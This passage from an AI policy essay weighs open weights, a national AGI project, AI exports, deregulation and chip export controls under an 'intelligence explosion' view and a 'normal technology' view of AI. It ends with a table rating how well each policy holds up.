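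Kokotajlo also suggests limiting how companies divide their compute, for example by requiring 80 percent to go to customers and 20 percent to research. Such a rule could slow automated research while increasing the supply of AI to businesses. On the diffusion view, the rule would still hold back better models for no good reason, but a government could easily repeal it.

The case for open weights depends more clearly on which belief one holds, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They class most of their resilience measures as "no regret" policies, which help however AI develops. They put open model releases and other ways to promote competition in a separate category because these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

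If AI is a normal technology, open weights have large benefits. Small firms can adapt the models to their needs, and safety researchers outside the big companies can study them in depth. Open weights also make it less likely that everyone will depend on the same few models. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could similarly affect many users at once.

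On the explosion view, a published model could give every rival an automated researcher. Defenders of openness reply that rivals will soon have similar models anyway, and Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail closed ones by four months. But a four-month lead could be decisive if research runs at ten times its present pace. Being ready to change course is also of limited use, because a government that blocks future releases still cannot recall models already published.

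CFG recommends research to make models more resistant to misuse, so that developers can publish them more safely. The research is worth funding under both beliefs, but anyone who has a model's weights can try to train the safeguards away. For now, both sides can reasonably accept open models that are well behind the frontier. Publishing the most capable models is a good policy only if the diffusion view is right or governments have found another way to prevent an explosion. Kokotajlo considers a monopoly on AI terrible and wants many companies and countries to reach the frontier, but under an agreement that prevents an explosion by stopping any of them from racing ahead.

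### One national project

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. A single project would be easier to guard than several companies, and it would end the race among American developers. Hastings-Woodhouse describes one way to create it, in which the government might use the Defense Production Act to buy so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the government could do this in practice.

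The proposal for a national project divides even people who expect an explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rivals would sabotage it, and Kokotajlo fears that a president who controlled superintelligence could end American democracy. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for a national project without taking a position on whether to have one. Congress would create a board of technical experts who could block the training of new models. Development would stop at agreed levels of risk, and the project's leaders could abandon the race if they found they could not win it safely. These safeguards would work only if the president obeyed the board.

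A centralised project is the riskiest policy to adopt on a mistaken belief in an intelligence explosion. On the diffusion view, it would take chips and skilled people away from the firms that could put AI to use. Dissolving the project would not restore the companies it had displaced, and a government might be unwilling to give up the systems it had built.

Some preparations make sense even without a belief in an intelligence explosion. Since 1959, American intelligence agencies have had a special channel for urgent warnings. In its first year, the channel cut the time these warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar channel for news of dangerous AI capabilities. Private laboratories could use one too, and it would cost little if they never needed it.

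### Exporting complete systems and removing rules

On the diffusion view, the Trump administration's programme to export complete AI packages is a promising way to gain influence, because foreign firms that build their services on American systems provide revenue and have less reason to buy Chinese ones. On the explosion view, the programme sends scarce chips abroad and may put model weights in more places where spies can steal them. Supporters can answer that foreign sales help pay for research and that allies will buy from someone else if America refuses.

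Buyers also worry about depending on foreign suppliers. CFG warns that if a few companies come to dominate AI, Europe could have to use foreign platforms whose terms it cannot set. Ramzanali describes a similar problem inside the United States. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market and also design chips, build models and invest in AI companies. Some cloud companies have given the firms they invest in better access to computing than other start-ups get. He recommends rules like those governments once applied to railways, including equal treatment of customers, and rules that let different companies' systems work together. Such rules would make an American package less risky for a foreign buyer, because the buyer could replace one part without losing the rest.

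Both sides could accept chip sales to close allies if the chips stayed in secure data centres and the developers kept control of the model weights. The case for unrestricted exports depends on the diffusion view, and delivered chips are hard to recover if that view proves wrong.

Deregulation can help adoption when a rule is obsolete or unclear. But some rules speed up adoption, as the rules for small drones did. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2000 US law that made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. Removing a frontier laboratory's duty to report incidents does not make it easier for a hospital to adopt AI.

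Supporters of a free market argue that companies already have good reason to avoid disasters, which would ruin their reputations and bring stricter laws. Winter and Bullock partly agree, but reply that companies under competitive pressure may spend too little on safety, and that much of the harm would fall on other people. Legislators worried about the cost of reporting duties can exempt small developers. A government that leaves these duties out could add them later, but it might never learn what it had missed before then. Deregulation can therefore be a good policy on the diffusion view, but dropping reporting duties is a mistake under either belief.

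### The policies compared

Whether chip export controls hold up depends on how well governments can enforce them and how easily rivals can catch up, and neither belief settles those questions. Thompson could understand a policy of treating AI as normal and letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who do treat it as normal, think reasonable people can disagree about the controls. Kokotajlo's list of useful near-term policies includes "enforcing or repealing export controls", which suggests he sees little point in rules that smugglers can evade.

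The table's ratings are judgements, and they apply to the version of each policy described in the first column. "Cost if wrong" means what would be lost if the belief that best supports the policy turned out to be false.

| Policy | Benefit under explosion view | Benefit under diffusion view | Cost if wrong | Reversibility | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and independent audit | High | Medium | Low | High, except for leaked secrets | Holds up |
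| Government AI expertise | High | High | Low | High | Holds up |
| Weight security against criminals and insiders | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Holds up |
| Weight security against the most capable states | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Depends on explosion view |
| Cyber and biological defence | High | High | Low | High | Holds up |
| Stronger general electricity supply | Medium | High | Low | Low, but useful anyway | Holds up |
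| Skilled immigration | High | High | Low | Medium | Holds up, with checks at frontier laboratories |
| Careful government adoption | High | High | Low | High while skilled staff remain | Holds up |
| Centralised national AGI project | Disputed | Very low | Very high | Low | Depends on explosion view, and doubtful even then |
| Licensing of frontier development | High if officials are competent | Low | Medium to high | Medium | Depends on explosion view |
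| Open weights at the frontier | Negative without an agreement | High | Potentially very high | None after release | Depends on diffusion view |
| Export of complete AI systems | Mixed | High | Medium | Low after delivery | Depends on diffusion view, except for secure sales to allies |
| Deregulation without reporting duties | Negative | Mixed | High | Medium | Fails unless reporting stays |
| Chip export controls | High if catching up is hard | Low to medium | Medium | Low once China has built substitutes | Conditional on enforcement and catch-up difficulty |
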